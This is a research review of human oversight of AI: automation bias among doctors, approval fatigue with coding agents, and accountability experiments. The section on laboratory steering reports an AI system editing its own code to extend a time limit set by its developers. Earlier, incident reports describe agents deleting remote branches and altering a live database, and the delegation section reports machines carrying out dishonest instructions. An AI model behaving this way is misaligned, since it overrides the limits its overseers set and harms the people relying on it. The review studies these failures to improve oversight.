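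Automation bias may partly reflect how people take advice in general when they are uncertain. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, cites an experiment that gave doctors the same wrong advice, labelled as coming from an AI system or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount under both labels. This suggests that a human second opinion can mislead doctors in the same way.

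### Expertise, explanations and training

Expertise helps prevent errors of commission. The very experienced radiologists resisted wrong ratings better than their juniors and did just as well when the rating was right, so they were not merely ignoring the machine. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 simulation with trainee radiologists, the more advanced trainees' odds of being swayed were about a tenth of the others' (odds ratio 0.09). But only about 20 trainees took part, they worked from written descriptions instead of images, and the researchers call for larger studies.

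The evidence on omission errors is less encouraging. In the 1998 cockpit study, experienced pilots were more prone to them than inexperienced ones, and the Nottingham readers who missed so many unmarked cancers were working professionals. Experts can use their knowledge to see what is wrong with a bad suggestion, but an unmarked image has no suggestion for them to check.

Explanations of AI predictions have helped less than their designers hoped. *From model failure to system harm* summarises a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which systematically biased AI lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that accuracy was 61.7% with the biased predictions alone and 63.9% with image-based explanations added, which should have helped clinicians notice the bias. That difference could easily be due to chance.

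In the 2025 study *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, doctors diagnosing rare blood diseases saw a language model's answer first and then its reasoning. When the answer was biased, their own diagnoses often failed to improve or got worse, and seeing the reasoning did not reduce the effect. The odds ratio was about 46 before they saw the reasoning and 54 afterwards. The confidence intervals ran from about 6 or 7 into the thousands, so the study found harm but could not estimate its size precisely.

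One reason may be that people who see an answer first tend to reason backwards from it to the facts, as Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) describe in *Beyond Recommendations*. The paper also describes how explanations can induce blind trust, even in experts. This fits research described in Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, in which doctors mostly used a model's explanation to check their own thinking, but those who saw the AI's suggestion before forming their own view deferred to it noticeably more.

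The doctors in Pakistan still accepted some wrong advice after AI training. It is unknown whether the training helped, because, as Sánchez notes, the trial had no untrained group. Skitka's second experiment compared kinds of training in 144 students, who flew the simulator alone or in pairs soon after their lesson and had six chances to follow a wrong instruction. Students who had ordinary training followed 3.84 on average, and those who had learned about omission and commission errors followed 2.59, about a third fewer. Learning about these errors had no effect on omissions. Telling students that they must verify every instruction made no reliable difference, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to each one.

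### Rejecting correct advice

Doctors also sometimes reject correct advice, which researchers call "under-reliance". The scepticism that protects experts from bad suggestions can also lead them to reject good ones. Researchers call a general tendency to reject a machine's advice "algorithm aversion". Medical Economics, summarising a 2026 essay in the medical journal JAMA, reports that roughly 75% of studies find this aversion, and that it is strongest among highly trained experts, including physicians.

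*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports the most frequently cited trial on this point. Fifty doctors worked through complex cases, half with conventional references alone and half with GPT-4 as well. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, an adjusted difference of 2 points with a confidence interval from −4 to 8. Access to GPT-4 barely improved the doctors' scores, even though the model alone scored 92%.

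The researchers suggested that doctors dismissed the model's correct answers, but also that they wrote poor prompts. The trial tested neither explanation, and doctors whose prompts never produced the correct answer had no chance to reject it.

Training may matter more here than it does for wrong advice. KAUST reports a 27.5-point gain in an earlier trial from the same research programme as the Pakistan study, and credits a course in AI literacy. But according to the abstract of the trial's paper, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, all 60 doctors had taken the course, so the trial did not isolate the course's effect. If training does lead doctors to use a model more, it will help them when the model is right but also expose them to more of its errors.

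Over-reliance and under-reliance on AI can coexist in the same profession. Of the 57 studies in a 2026 scoping review, *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, ten described over-reliance or related biases. In others, clinicians dismissed alerts, or lost trust sharply after an error even though the system was performing as expected. In a 2025 study, 223 dermatologists followed correct advice more than incorrect advice but relied mostly on their own judgment.

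Counting only commission errors gives a misleading picture of who is using AI well. Suppose a model is right in 90 of 100 cases and a doctor working alone would be right in 75. If the doctor always follows the model, they make 10 mistakes, all of them commission errors. Always ignoring it would lead to 25 mistakes but no commission errors, so the doctor would score better on a test of automation bias while being wrong more often. The doctor needs to be able to tell the model's good answers from its bad ones, and a study can measure this only if it includes both.

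### Planted errors and everyday practice

Researchers have to plant errors, or select cases that contain them, because waiting for rare errors to occur would take too long. Wrong suggestions made up 30% of the main 2023 mammography test and half of the advice given to one group in Pakistan. In Nottingham, the AI was wrong on 28 of the 60 cases. Sánchez observes that the 30% rate in the 2023 test far exceeds the error rate of systems in clinical use.

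The very experienced radiologists were 36.8 percentage points less accurate when the suggestion was wrong. With wrong suggestions in 30% of cases, that amounts to about 11 extra misrated mammograms in every 100. If only 1% of suggestions were wrong and they behaved the same way, there would be about 0.4 per 100.

A radiologist who sees 12 wrong suggestions in 40 images has many chances to grow suspicious. In the Berlin experiments, students who had seen the aid fail once were much less likely to accept a later wrong diagnosis. Doctors who use a system that errs once in several hundred cases may seldom see it fail, and could be more likely to accept an error when one occurs.

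The experiments also leave out most of a doctor's job. A fictitious patient cannot answer follow-up questions or return a week later with new symptoms, and nobody suffers if the diagnosis is wrong. Doctors in real clinics have more ways to catch an error, but less time to use them. In *Over-Relying on Reliance*, Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue that measures of trust, reliance and performance on the AI's own task often do not show when AI is useful to clinicians.

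A single session also cannot show how doctors change over time. Over several months, a radiologist might learn which tumours the software tends to miss and search for those with special care, or might find the software right so often that they gradually stop searching. The colonoscopy study discussed under deskilling compares doctors' work before and after months with AI, but it measures how well they detect growths without the AI, not how they respond to its mistakes. To measure that, a hospital would have to record the doctor's first opinion, the AI's advice, the final decision and what the patient turned out to have, for the same doctors over several months.

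## Approving and supervising the actions of AI agents

A doctor who consults a diagnostic program usually gets one piece of advice per patient, while a developer supervising a coding agent may answer dozens or hundreds of permission requests a day. Most of these requests are trivial, but each "yes" lets the agent act on a real computer. Software companies have relied heavily on these answers to stop an agent's mistakes before they do damage.

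### How a coding agent asks for permission

A coding agent combines a language model with a program that carries out the model's proposals on the user's computer. The program compares each proposed action with a list of rules. It usually lets the model read and search files without the user's approval. If the model proposes changing a file or running a command, the program pauses and shows the user a prompt. The user can allow the action, refuse it, or tell the program to stop showing prompts for actions of that kind.

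Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes mistakes from the company's internal incident log. In one, an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (parallel versions of the code) from the remote copy of a project. In another, an agent tried to restructure a live database. Developers routinely run commands like these, so an overseer has to know both what a command does and whether the task calls for it.

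Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about how they decide whether to let an agent act. The practitioners weighed the risk and scope of the action, whether it fitted the task, how well they knew the agent, and where it was running. They best understood what they could see, such as changed files and logs, and were less sure what the agent did out of view.

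Approval prompts often give overseers little information. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in released products show the raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains. Even someone who reads that prompt carefully can't tell from it what the code will do.

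### How users stop approving each action

In Understanding AI's *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard*, a journalist testing Claude Code often didn't understand what the agent was about to do or why. Repeatedly approving commands soon became annoying, so the journalist gave the agent blanket permission for many common ones.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version of Claude Code had written a rule that lets some commands run without an approval prompt. That share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Some of these rules allow any command. Many more allow anything that runs through Python or Node, which is nearly as permissive, because an agent can write a script to do almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with approval prompts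 turned off.

A safer way to reduce approval prompts is to use a sandbox, a closed-off environment in which commands cannot reach the rest of the computer. Anthropic found that letting agents act inside a sandbox without asking for approval cut prompts by 84%. But users have to set up the sandbox correctly, and it hinders agents that need the internet or other parts of the computer. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), which compares commercial agents, found that the only alternative to constant prompts was often an automatic reviewer that users had little or no control over.

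People may switch off approval prompts without having thought the choice through. In a study of 16 people for *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 said they used "Always Allow" simply to get rid of prompts, and only three said they read prompts carefully. Salerno and colleagues therefore advise designers not to treat repeated approval as a stable preference. Otherwise, a choice made out of impatience can become a standing rule that still applies months later, when the agent is working on something more dangerous.

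*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of agents harming people's files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the approval prompt hadn't made clear what would happen to the files (some reports involved both). The reports show that people lost files both with and without approval prompts, but they can't show how much riskier it is to switch the prompts off, since nobody knows how many sessions ran that way without harm.

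### Do people read the prompts?

Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from answering many requests for permission. It predates AI agents. Salerno and colleagues cite studies of phone permissions and browser warnings in which people's attention was limited and declined with repeated exposure. Gomes and McPeak, writing for the coding-tool company Cursor, report the same problem with agents, saying that after enough prompts "people stop reading carefully".

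Anthropic's figures from August 2026 seem to confirm this. Users of Claude Code approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for a whole job.

The 97% figure is weak evidence that people approve commands carelessly, because most of the commands were probably safe, as Anthropic acknowledges. If one command in a thousand were harmful, a perfect overseer would approve 99.9% of them. The contrast with plans is more suggestive, but people also reject plans for reasons other than safety. A user may turn down a safe plan because they would rather build the feature another way, but they would seldom have a similar reason to reject a command that lists the files in a folder. To find out whether people notice dangerous commands, researchers would have to plant some among the commands people review.

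Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers hired through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, stopped it. About 17% did so when the command came early in the session, compared with about 5% when it came after 50 or more prompts.

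The drop from 17% to 5% is consistent with both approval fatigue and complacency, since a tester who has answered 50 prompts is tired of them and has also seen 50 harmless commands in a row. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the comparison is between different people. Those who had already answered 50 prompts may have been clicking through them quickly from the start.

Fatigue also doesn't explain most of the failures. Early in the session, before testers had much time to tire, about 83% of them still approved the dangerous command. Some may not have understood it, and others may have brought the habit of clicking "yes" from their own work. They also had little reason to worry, because the project wasn't theirs and nothing they cared about could break. But people who know someone is evaluating them may take more care than usual. It is hard to say which influence was stronger.

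The 5% is hard to interpret because Anthropic does not report how often the testers refused harmless commands. Ordinary users refuse about 3% of all prompts. If the testers refused harmless commands at a similar rate, then late in a session they were hardly more likely to refuse a dangerous command than a harmless one.

The company published the results to justify making an automatic check, rather than human approval, the default for many customers, so it had an interest in showing that human approval works badly. It also describes the planted commands only as clearly dangerous, which means outsiders cannot judge how hard they were to spot. Still, the reported figure is low enough that it would be worrying even if the true one were two or three times higher.

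In an experiment by Yan, which Salerno and colleagues describe, 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Most of the actions in which the agent overstepped its task went ahead because a person had explicitly approved them. Having people write rules in advance blocked less overreach than having them approve each action.

### Decay, or attention better placed

In Anthropic's February 2026 study of Claude Code, users more often let the agent run without any approval as they gained experience, but they also interrupted it more. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share had passed 40%. Users with about ten sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns (a turn is the work that follows one instruction), and experienced users did so in about 9%.

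These numbers are consistent with vigilance declining as users tire of the prompts, switch them off, and leave them off when nothing bad happens. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that even experienced users intervene in fewer than 10% of turns. The longest 0.1% of turns also got longer, from at least about 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to more than 45 minutes by January 2026, although the typical turn still took about 45 seconds.

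The rise in interruptions does not rule out this explanation. Someone who approves each action can object by refusing a prompt, but someone who has switched off the prompts can object only by interrupting. A user who gets three prompts per turn and refuses 3% of them would object in about 9% of turns without ever interrupting. Experienced users may therefore object no more often than beginners.

Anthropic prefers a more favourable explanation, that experienced users have moved their attention to where it is more useful. Its test of the paid testers makes this more plausible, because users lose little by giving up a check that catches so little. Users do seem to engage with plans. In Anthropic's later study of 400,000 sessions, people with more expertise in the subject also got more work out of each instruction. An expert's instruction set off about 12 actions by the agent, compared with about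 five for a novice's.

Giving the agent more freedom did not seem to hurt experts' results. Novices' sessions ended in success backed by firm evidence, such as passing tests, 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. However, Claude rated both expertise and success from the same transcripts, and it treated what users asked to have verified as a sign of expertise. That alone could produce some of the link between expertise and success.

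The change with experience also has more ordinary explanations. Anthropic notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more correction, and that the default settings lead beginners towards approving each action. Software is also unusually easy to check after the fact because people can run it. Users who stay for 750 sessions may already have been more trusting, or more skilled, than those who gave up after ten.

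Both accounts are probably true of many users. A developer can be right to stop reading every command and still fail to replace that check with a better one. The usage data cannot show how often this happens, because they record when people stepped in but not when they should have.

A missed command also matters less if someone can undo it. Anthropic classified only 0.8% of agents' actions on its developer interface as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. A user who lets the agent run and then reviews the outcome can repair most mistakes with some extra time, but the review comes too late to prevent the few irreversible actions.

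### Checking the finished work: "Looks Fine to Me"

Developers who let an agent run freely usually count on finding mistakes at the end. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested how well people do this. They first interviewed 12 regular AI users. Some said they deliberately skipped checks on unimportant work, and one called it "more of a discipline problem" than a lack of awareness. Others did not notice that they had stopped checking until something went wrong, as when an AI system cited an article that did not exist.

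In the main experiment, 36 people with at least basic knowledge of Python completed six short tasks with a coding agent. The agent wrote code, and participants could read and edit it, ask the agent about it, and run it with their own inputs. The code had to pass automatic checks before participants could submit it, and they were warned in the instructions that these checks covered only basic functions.

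Each participant went through three conditions twice. In one, the agent's code was correct. In another, it contained a silent defect but passed the checks. In the third, the code failed the checks, and a comment pointed out the problem. The order varied between participants, and everyone saw the results of their first three solutions before starting the last three.

Participants found and fixed 39% of the silent defects for which the researchers had a result (28 of 71). The rate ranged from 8% to 75% across tasks, so the average depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. In 34 of the 43 failures (79%), the participant rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

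The researchers separate three things that people often mean by oversight:

- **Perceived oversight** is how carefully and successfully a person thinks they have checked the work.
- **Behavioural oversight** is what others can see them do, such as reading the code, running it or asking the agent questions.
- **Effective oversight** is whether they find the defect and fix it.

In one task, the agent had to write code that added up a club member's charges and subtracted refunds, but the code ignored refunds. A participant could rerun the supplied example, ask the agent to check its work, and test a cancelled charge without exposing the fault. Entering a charge and an equal refund would have exposed it at once, since the balance should be zero.

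The researchers traced how far participants got with each silent defect:

| Step reached | First round (36 defects) | Second round (35 defects) |
|---|---|---|
| Did more than run the required checks | 33 | 32 |
| Tested something relevant to the task | 18 | 22 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 15 | 20 |
| Recognised the defect | 11 | 19 |
| Fixed the defect, by any route | 10 | 18 |

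Nearly all participants did some extra checking, so a manager who counted checks would have rated them as diligent. The most common failure came at the next step, where many participants checked in a general way without asking what could be wrong with this particular code. In five cases, participants produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it, much like the Berlin students who opened the right readings but still accepted the wrong diagnosis.

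Participants did better in the second round mainly because they recognised more of the defects. They checked about as much as before. Seeing their earlier results may have helped. One participant, who had expected to pass all three tasks but failed one, began to suspect a trap in the questions. Developers at work seldom get such prompt and complete feedback on the defects they miss.

Participants' confidence hardly fell between the rounds and was nearly as high for missed defects as for fixed ones. Their ratings of their own thoroughness were more informative. Among people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other, most said they had checked more thoroughly on the one they fixed. But people who generally rated themselves highly were not necessarily more thorough than those who gave themselves low ratings, so an employer could not use such ratings to compare staff.

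People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the silent-defect tasks they got right and 5.8 minutes on those they got wrong, though some of the extra time presumably went on the repair. They also spent a larger share of that time without typing, 62% compared with 43%. Software that measured diligence by keystrokes would have missed any reading and thinking they did then. Eye movements and heart measurements did not reliably distinguish success from failure.

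More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. This casts some doubt on the idea that people learn to supervise agents just by using them, at least where finding a defect depends on understanding the code.

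Any alertness that participants gained from a visible failure seemed to disappear after a single success. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came straight after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 (9%) when a task with correct code came in between.

The difference was statistically significant, but the 11 cases came from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. Participants fixed about two in five silent defects that came before the visible failure in a round. If one success merely cancelled the effect of a failure, detection should have fallen back to about that level, not to 9%, so chance or the difficulty of the tasks probably accounts for part of the gap. In the Berlin experiments, one early error by the aid still seemed to protect people after 20 correct diagnoses, which also suggests that alertness can last longer.

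### Auditing, monitoring and steering in a laboratory

To find a silent defect, an overseer has to know which test would expose it. Passi and Singh watched experts work this out during fieldwork for the research institute Data & Society at a computational biology laboratory, where scientists were testing whether agents could carry out ordinary research tasks in a way other scientists would accept. Passi and Singh distinguish between auditing an agent's work afterwards, monitoring the agent while it runs, and steering it beforehand.

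Auditing let the team catch the agent that had used one fruit fly to represent a whole group. Asking the agent to explain what it had done would have been easier, but Passi and Singh warn against relying on such explanations, which can be incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect.

Another task shows what someone might look for during a run. The agent had to decide whether a fly's leg was on the ground or swinging through the air in each frame of a video. Ryo, the lead researcher, plotted the positions of the left and right front legs on a simple graph. A walking fly moves them alternately, so the two lines should rise and fall in turn. If they don't, something has already gone wrong and there is no point in reading further.

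Ryo could also inspect the next step. The agent calculated each leg's speed, smoothed out the noise, and labeled the leg as swinging when its speed was above a cutoff and on the ground when it was below. These labels make sense only while the fly is walking, so the agent also had to match them with a second file that recorded when the fly walked.

Labels can be matched to the wrong frames without making the graph look wrong. Python numbers the first frame zero, while MATLAB, another programming language, numbers it one. An agent that moves data between them without allowing for this shifts every label by one frame. The code still runs, and the graph still shows the legs alternating. A well-chosen cue lets an expert spot some faults in seconds, but it doesn't reveal others, such as this one.

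The team examined the agents' outputs and logs after each run, when there was time to think, rather than watching live. Someone monitoring a working agent would have to spot the same cues while its plan kept changing, and quickly enough to stop the agent.

Steering avoids some of this pressure by moving the effort to the start, through steps such as giving instructions, limiting which files the agent can access, and agreeing on a plan. The laboratory's scientists disagreed about how much to specify. A short prompt gave the agent the goal and the data and left the method open. A long one added intermediate steps, file conventions and helper functions. In a small trial, the agent did slightly better with the long prompt but cost more to run.

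Rachel, who supervised the project, worried that a long prompt could "smuggle a solution" into the task, so that the agent's success would reflect the scientists' ability rather than its own. Ordinary users face a similar problem. If they spell out more of the method, the agent has less room to go wrong but also saves them less work, and they have to foresee the mistakes they want to prevent.

Even a clear limit works only if the agent cannot change it. Passi and Singh describe the AI Scientist, a system Sakana AI introduced in 2024 to automate research. Its developers set a time limit on experiments. When some ran over, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. An overseer who had set the limit and turned to other work would have believed it still applied.

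## Shared responsibility: effort and honesty when a machine is the partner

Sharing a task can change how responsible people feel for the result, even when they keep paying attention. In diffusion of responsibility, each party makes less effort or feels less duty when another party shares the task. The psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané demonstrated this in 1968 by letting students overhear what sounded like another student having a seizure. Before it ended, 85% of the students who thought nobody else could hear it went for help, compared with 31% of those who thought four other people could.

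Social loafing is the tendency to work less hard on a task in a team than alone. It affects monitoring as well as physical work. Skitka cites a 1989 experiment in which people looked for brief flashes on a computer screen, and groups of three made more than twice as many errors as people working alone. People seem to loaf partly because they feel less responsible for the task. *Collaborating with Virtual Assistants in Organizations* describes a brainstorming experiment with 140 people in which diffusion of responsibility helped explain why people loafed more in larger and more scattered teams.

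Complacency is a separate problem from feeling less responsible. An accountant might read every line of a tax return that software prepared and still consider any mistake the software company's responsibility. A doctor might feel entirely responsible for a diagnosis and still skip a reading because the program has been right for months. Seeing the software fail could make the doctor check more, but it would do little to change the accountant, who already checks and doesn't feel responsible for the errors.

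### Inspecting circuit boards after a robot

People put in less effort when their partner does the job well, when their own work duplicates the partner's, and when nobody can tell who contributed what. The first two conditions apply to anyone who double-checks a reliable machine, and the third often does too.

Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, tested whether people put in less effort when they work with a robot. They had 42 students look for scratches, cracked components and soldering faults in 320 pictures of circuit boards. Each picture stayed blurred except inside a small window that the student moved with the mouse, so the computer could record how much of each board the student looked at and for how long.

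One group worked alone, while the other received boards with red marks on the defects that a robotic arm called Panda had supposedly already found. The inspection was staged, and the researchers had prepared the marks themselves. They marked every defect in the first 240 pictures but left five of the 24 defects in the last 80 unmarked.

Students working alone found an average of 4.23 of those five defects, while students working after the robot found 3.30. Yet both groups uncovered about 90% of each picture and spent similar amounts of time on it. Both also said they had put in a lot of effort, done a very good job and felt responsible for the task.

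Diffusion of responsibility explains these results poorly, because the students who followed the robot reported no weaker sense of duty and searched just as much. Cymek and colleagues suggest that these students moved the window as usual but thought less about what it showed, like some students in the life-support simulation.

The lower score may also have come mostly from how rare unmarked defects were, rather than from having a partner. Students working alone came across 24 unmarked defects in every 80 pictures, which gave them constant practice. Those who followed the robot saw none in their first 240 pictures, and people tend to miss more of what they are searching for when it is rare. Testing a third group that worked alone on boards with equally few defects would help separate the two explanations. The difference is also statistically fragile, because the reported p-value of 0.029 is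 consistent with a one-sided test, which looks for a difference only in the predicted direction. A two-sided test would give about 0.06.

An earlier experiment with a robot found almost the reverse. People filling gift bags with cotton balls were as fast and accurate in a team with a robot as alone, but they tended to report less effort with the robot.

The evidence is clearer when both partners are human. Cymek and Manzey had people check the quality of chemical products one after the other. Second checkers who saw that the first made almost no errors checked less often over time and missed more defects than people who checked alone. The first person's reliability seems to matter a great deal. According to *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, past studies found that people did not loaf when their partner was moderately reliable, and a poor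 partner can even make people work harder. If the same holds for machines, overseers will be more inclined to loaf as AI systems improve.

### Adding a second person

Organisations that doubt one overseer often add another. Skitka tested the effect of adding a second person in the experiment that compared kinds of training. In it, 48 students flew the simulator alone and 96 flew in pairs. In each pair, the pilot steered and pressed all the buttons, while the co-pilot helped watch the instruments and worked through a list of multiplication problems. The researchers told both that they were responsible for monitoring.

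Pairs did no better than individuals. Across the whole experiment, crews on average missed 1.85 of the six events that the automated aid failed to announce and followed 3.25 of its six wrong instructions.

In theory, a second person could have helped a lot. Someone who misses 1.85 of six events misses about 31% of them. If two people each missed 31% independently, both would miss the same event only about 10% of the time, or about 0.6 events out of six. With 48 crews of each kind, the experiment would probably have detected an improvement close to that size.

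The co-pilots may have been too busy with arithmetic to watch, or may have left the watching to the pilot. The two students also relied on the same aid, so both could easily miss an event that it failed to announce. Their errors were therefore far from independent. The scores cannot show which cause mattered most. A parallel NASA study found that two-person crews of professional pilots made these errors too, but it had no lone pilots for comparison. Both arrangements differ from aircraft maintenance inspections, where a second person examines the finished work independently.

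Some students also seem to have handed responsibility to the aid. In Skitka's first experiment, those who agreed that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" made more errors of both kinds. The correlation was 0.44 for omission errors and higher for commission errors. However, students answered this question after the flights, so some may have been describing what they had done rather than an attitude that caused it.

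### Which kinds of accountability reduce errors

*Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure* (Wilkins, 2019) distinguishes responsibility from accountability, although the terms are often used as synonyms. Responsibility is an obligation to do something, and accountability is being prepared to explain one's actions to someone else. A developer may be responsible for reviewing an agent's code without expecting anyone to ask how they reviewed it.

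In an experiment published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick found that students in a simulated cockpit showed less automation bias when they expected to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. What people have to answer for matters, because someone who expects questions only about speed has a reason to check less.

*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes a similar benefit among 52 students identifying targets in a simulated combat task. Students whose aid was right 60% of the time made more errors than those whose aid was right 80% of the time, but this difference disappeared among students whom the researchers held accountable.

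Imposed accountability did not help the professional pilots whom Mosier and colleagues studied, perhaps because pilots already expect to answer for their mistakes. Students in a laboratory normally answer to nobody, so the promise of an interview changes their situation much more. If this explanation is right, the effect of a new accountability rule would be smaller in a hospital or an airline than in the student experiments.

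The timing of accountability also seems to matter. Wilkins cites a 1999 review by Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock, which found that accountability helps most when people don't know what their audience thinks and learn, before they decide, that they will have to explain themselves. People who know the audience's opinion tend to drift towards it, and those who have already committed themselves tend to look for reasons why they were right. A manager meets neither condition if they announce that the company likes its new AI system and ask about an error only after it has caused harm.

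Accountability can also take time and effort away from other work. In *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*, people who expected to justify their strategy shared more resources with an AI partner and took longer to decide. Their scores fell while their partner's rose. All these experiments were short, and Wilkins notes that nobody knows how long the effects of accountability last.

### Accountability in service work

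*When humans stop thinking* (Le and Kunz, 2026) names a lack of accountability for checking as the main driver of complacency about AI. It reports six experiments in which 1,370 people imagined doing a service job with help from AI. In the first, participants worked for a marketing agency and had to accept or reject four AI-written posts for a clothes shop. One post wrongly said the shop never closed, and another offered free shipping on all orders when the offer applied only to those over $50. Some participants read that they must check everything thoroughly and justify their decisions to a manager. The others read that basic checking was enough and that no manager would review the posts.

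Participants who felt less accountable reported more complacency, which Le and Kunz define as deliberately not checking AI output. More complacent people were more likely to accept the two false posts but no more likely to accept the two accurate ones. The same pattern appeared among 160 retail workers who reviewed an AI summary of customer feedback. The summary included praise no customer had given.

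"Primary driver" is too strong for this evidence. The main analyses use how accountable people said they felt, rather than which instructions they had received. Conscientious people may both feel more accountable and be less neglectful, in which case neither causes the other. Felt accountability explained only about 4% to 15% of the variation in complacency. Because the jobs were imaginary, nobody risked losing a customer or a bonus by approving a false post.

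In a later experiment that bears directly on diffusion of responsibility, participants coordinated appointments at a clinic, and the AI produced a schedule that left out a break the doctor had asked for. More complacent participants were less willing to oversee the AI's output if they had read that their work was closely tied to a team's, but complacency made no detectable difference among those who read that they worked independently. Lower stakes are unlikely to explain this result, because the team version also warned that errors could disrupt everyone's work, which should have encouraged checking.

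Another experiment compared accountability for results with accountability for following procedure. An AI-written letter blamed a customer's power supply for a faulty television, although the diagnostic report pointed to a possible defect in the set. More complacent people were more inclined to trust the letter when their employer judged them on procedure, but not when it judged them on results.

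This is surprising, because Lerner and Tetlock found that people generally think more carefully when they have to account for how they reached a decision than when they have to account only for how it turned out. Both findings may hold if the effect depends on what the procedure requires. A worker can complete a warranty checklist without comparing the letter with the diagnostic report. If the procedure required that comparison, following it would expose the error.

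### Asking a machine to lie

People who share a task with a machine might also ask it to do things they would not do themselves. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) studied this with a game in which people earned more money for reporting higher rolls of a die, so a participant who rolled a two could make a small profit by lying and reporting a six.

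Some participants reported their own die rolls, while others instructed a machine to report for them. Depending on the version, they wrote explicit rules, such as "if the roll is two, report two", chose the examples of past behaviour from which the machine would learn, or only set a goal on a scale from accuracy to profit.

According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, a release about the research, honesty depended heavily on the type of instruction:

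| How participants reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| In person | 95% |
| Through explicit rules for a machine | about 75% |
| By setting a goal for a machine | 12–16% |

Choosing the machine's training examples also led to more cheating than writing rules for it did. An earlier version of the paper, *Experimental evidence that delegating to intelligent machines can increase dishonest behaviour*, reports that these effects appeared whether or not people had a choice about delegating, so they can't be due only to dishonest people choosing to use the machine.

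A person who writes "if the roll is two, report six" has to spell out the lie, while someone who moves a dial towards profit gets the same money without saying anything false. They can also tell themselves that the machine chose how to earn it. Some participants may not have known how much cheating a middle setting would produce, so the lowest figures probably include some people who hadn't clearly decided to cheat.

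The game mainly tests temptation. Its players had no professional training or licence, no colleagues who would find out, and no patient or customer who would suffer. Overseers who approve faulty AI work usually gain nothing from the fault itself, though they save time by not looking for it. The 95% figure suggests that people still accepted the standard of honest reporting. They applied it much less when the dishonest act was no longer clearly their own. One session cannot show whether repeated delegation would weaken the standard itself.

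Even so, professionals often give AI agents goals rather than rules. A manager who tells an agent to bring the reported error rate below 1% by Friday never has to say "leave out the worst cases". The manager may not want that, but has an incentive not to ask how the agent reached the number. The game bears most directly on oversight here, because a vague instruction lets the overseer benefit from misconduct and gives them an excuse for not having known about it.

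Delegating to a person offers much the same excuse as delegating to a machine. Köbis and colleagues found that participants who gave instructions in ordinary language did not always ask machines to cheat more than they asked people to, but the machines were far more likely to carry out fully dishonest instructions. Employees who refuse improper orders help keep their managers honest, and a manager loses that protection when a compliant AI system takes the employee's place. Explicit prohibitions made the machines follow dishonest instructions less often but usually did not stop them from doing so altogether.

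### The moral crumple zone

Overseers may feel too little responsibility, but Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, is concerned that they may also receive too much of the blame. Her *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) describes accidents blamed on a human who had little control over the automated system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the nearest human absorbs the moral and legal blame for a failure, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

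In one of the best-known cases, an Uber test car in automated mode killed Elaine Herzberg in March 2018 as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety operator at the wheel, had been looking at a phone. The software had detected Herzberg more than five seconds before the crash but failed to recognise her as a pedestrian in the car's path. Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking for automated driving and, some months before the crash, had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one.

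Federal investigators named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause, and found that Uber had contributed by supervising its operators poorly and failing to guard against complacency. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of probation.

The case fits Elish's idea only in part, because Vasquez could brake and steer, and could probably have prevented the death by watching the road. But decades of research had shown that people monitor reliable automation poorly, so Uber had good reason to expect an operator to look away eventually. It is fair to hold Vasquez responsible for looking at a phone, and also to object that the person with the least influence over the system's design was the only one convicted.

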